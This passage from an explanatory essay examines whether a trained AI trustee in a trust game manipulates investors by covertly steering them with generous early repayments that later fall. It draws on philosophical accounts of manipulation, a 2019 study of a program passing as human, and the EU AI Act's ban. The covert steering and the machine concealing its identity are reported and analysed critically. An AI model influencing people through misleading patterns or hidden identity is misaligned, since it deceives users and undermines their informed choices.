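If manipulation is wrong only because of the harm it does, this person has no complaint when compared with never investing. But few philosophers, if any, hold this view. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Irving may be right to do this, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better. Harm to Tonya can't explain why, because she benefits.

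Another view is that steering is wrong when it is covert. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making. They consider the threat to autonomy a deeper harm than any financial loss. In the trust game, the investor sees the repayments but may not know their purpose, so the steering could count as covert. It is less clear that the trustee exploits a weakness, since trusting a partner who has treated you well is usually sensible.

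The philosopher Alan Strudler suggests the narrower test of whether the influence works only because the person doesn't know how it works. The informed group in the study proposed earlier would test this.

A third view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers imaginary cases such as a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking, but not a generous repayment, which the investor sees and can think about. A looser version covers any influence that gives people no good reason to act, but this seems too broad. It would make dressing up for a job interview manipulative, because one smart outfit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like.

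Two generous repayments are also weak evidence about the next eight rounds. But interviewers know that candidates dress up and can allow for it, while an investor may not know that this trustee overpays at the start. Massimo Renzo's account fits this difference better. In his view, manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it, by interfering with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The investor may reason well from misleading evidence.

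Robert Noggle's recent account is similar but simpler: manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake in this case would be the belief that high repayments will continue. If they do continue, or if the investor expects them to fall, there is no such mistake. The accounts therefore disagree about some versions of the game:

| What happened to the person | Harm, compared with never investing | Covertness | Induced mistake |
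|---|---|---|---|
| Expected high repayments to last, finished with 220 | No objection | Objection | Objection |
| Expected high repayments to last, finished with 180 | Objection | Objection | Objection |
| Predicted the fall but not its purpose, finished with 220 | No objection | Objection, if a hidden purpose is enough | No objection |
| Knew the pattern and its purpose, finished with 180 | Objection, unless knowing the risk excuses it | No objection | No objection |

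Renzo's account also requires intent, which a trained network may not have. Michael Klenk, who does not require an intention to mislead, describes manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the influencer wants. This describes FAIR's training quite well, because the reward did not depend on whether a repayment gave the investor an accurate picture. On a related view, the fault lies with designers who did not take enough care to prevent such influence.

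Other philosophers would be more lenient. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Sarah Buss points out that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that it is common in courtship. Sophie Gibert thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. FAIR made no promises in the trust game, so it's hard to name a right that it infringed by repaying less later, though the case would be different if it had promised to keep returning half.

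### When a good result is enough

Most philosophers accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, such as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On one view, manipulation is always wrong to some degree, but saving many lives outweighs that wrong. On another, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and it doesn't apply in some settings, such as poker, where bluffing doesn't wrong an opponent.

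The second view might excuse FAIR. People who play an investment game for a few cents may expect their partner to act strategically, as poker players do, but a customer dealing with a pension company does not expect to be playing a game. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which explains why the same generous opening might be acceptable in the investment game but not from the pension company.

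If a good result outweighs the wrong of hidden steering but doesn't remove it, there is still a reason to get that result honestly where possible. In the trust game, a trustee can often do so by openly promising to return half of the tripled amount and keeping the promise. In the common-pool experiment, people also preferred a simple rule that had been explained to them over a trained planner that had not. A fair outcome is therefore a weak excuse for hidden steering unless openness would prevent the outcome.

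### Does disclosure solve the problem?

Openness can have a downside. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half played with another person and half with a learning program that rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. In each group, the researchers misled roughly half the people about whether their partner was a person or a program.

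Overall, people cooperated with the program 46% of the time and with other people 41% of the time. The program did best when people believed it was human. Disclosing that it was a program reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. People's beliefs about their partner made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. Another 190 people knew they faced a program and read that people seem to do better if they treat it like a human, but this advice had essentially no effect.

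People who cooperated more with the program also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), so disclosure may have cost them money as well. Prejudice may explain only part of the loss. The program's target payoff fell as people defected, and it fell further when they knew they were playing with a program. With a lower target, the program did less to establish mutual cooperation, so its own learning may have helped keep cooperation low.

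Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues note that a machine can't ask for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would instead have to accept a general policy that lets machines deceive them in some situations. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen to prevent discrimination, though they consider hidden machines more ethically difficult. The cases also differ because the jury knows about the screen, while a person who has never heard of the policy doesn't know that anything is hidden.

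The argument for concealment also looks weaker now than it did in 2019. The experiment with GPT-5.2 differed from this one in many ways, but it shows that a machine able to talk to people can get high cooperation without pretending to be a person.

The 2019 disclosure covered only the partner's identity. An investor who knows the trustee is a program still doesn't know why it opens so generously. To give people a real chance to refuse the steering, the designer would have to disclose the objective and the likely pattern of repayments. The 2019 experiment can't show how much that would reduce cooperation. If people understood the disclosure, the steering would no longer be covert and they would no longer have mistaken expectations about repayment. But equality might still be the wrong standard of fairness, and people who went ahead anyway could still suffer losses.

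### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if they meet further conditions. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. If a system meets these conditions, nobody may place it on the market, put it into service or use it.

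A fair agent could meet most of these conditions. Visible repayments aren't subliminal, but a misleading opening might count as deceptive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban as covering systems that learn to deceive through reinforcement learning because deception improves their performance, even if no human intended it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees that the ban doesn't require an intention to manipulate. The Commission adds that an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour. An investor who doesn't know why the early repayments are so high lacks that understanding.

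The ban probably wouldn't apply here because the harm must be significant. The Act doesn't define significant harm, but the European Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The effect on each individual must still be significant, so a trivial loss to each of a million customers would apparently not be enough. In the 2020 trust game, someone who finished with 180 units would have lost 20 cents by playing, and someone who finished with 220 would have gained.

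Even subliminal influence can be lawful under this ban. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists subliminal encouragement to stop smoking as unlikely to cause significant harm. Hidden steering towards an equal split could be lawful for the same reason. But equal earnings would not be a defence if an agent steered a pensioner into a scheme that cost her much of her savings.

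Consent also matters. In the European Commission's example, a program that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language doesn't count as manipulative if it operates openly and users freely agree to it. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, also protects lawful medical treatment and does not treat ordinary, lawful commercial practices such as advertising as harmful manipulation in themselves.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the ban means, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

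The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force. The European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists harmful manipulation first among the prohibited practices. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes the newest prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and concern child sexual abuse material and sexual images that AI systems create without a person's consent.

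A laboratory study like the one in 2020 would probably fall outside the Act, which exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The exemption doesn't cover tests under real-world conditions or products developed from the research.

Other European rules may apply to those products even when nobody suffers significant harm. The AI Act also requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI. Consumer law prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have made. A company whose fair agent misled customers with a generous opening could therefore break the law even if every customer ended up better off.
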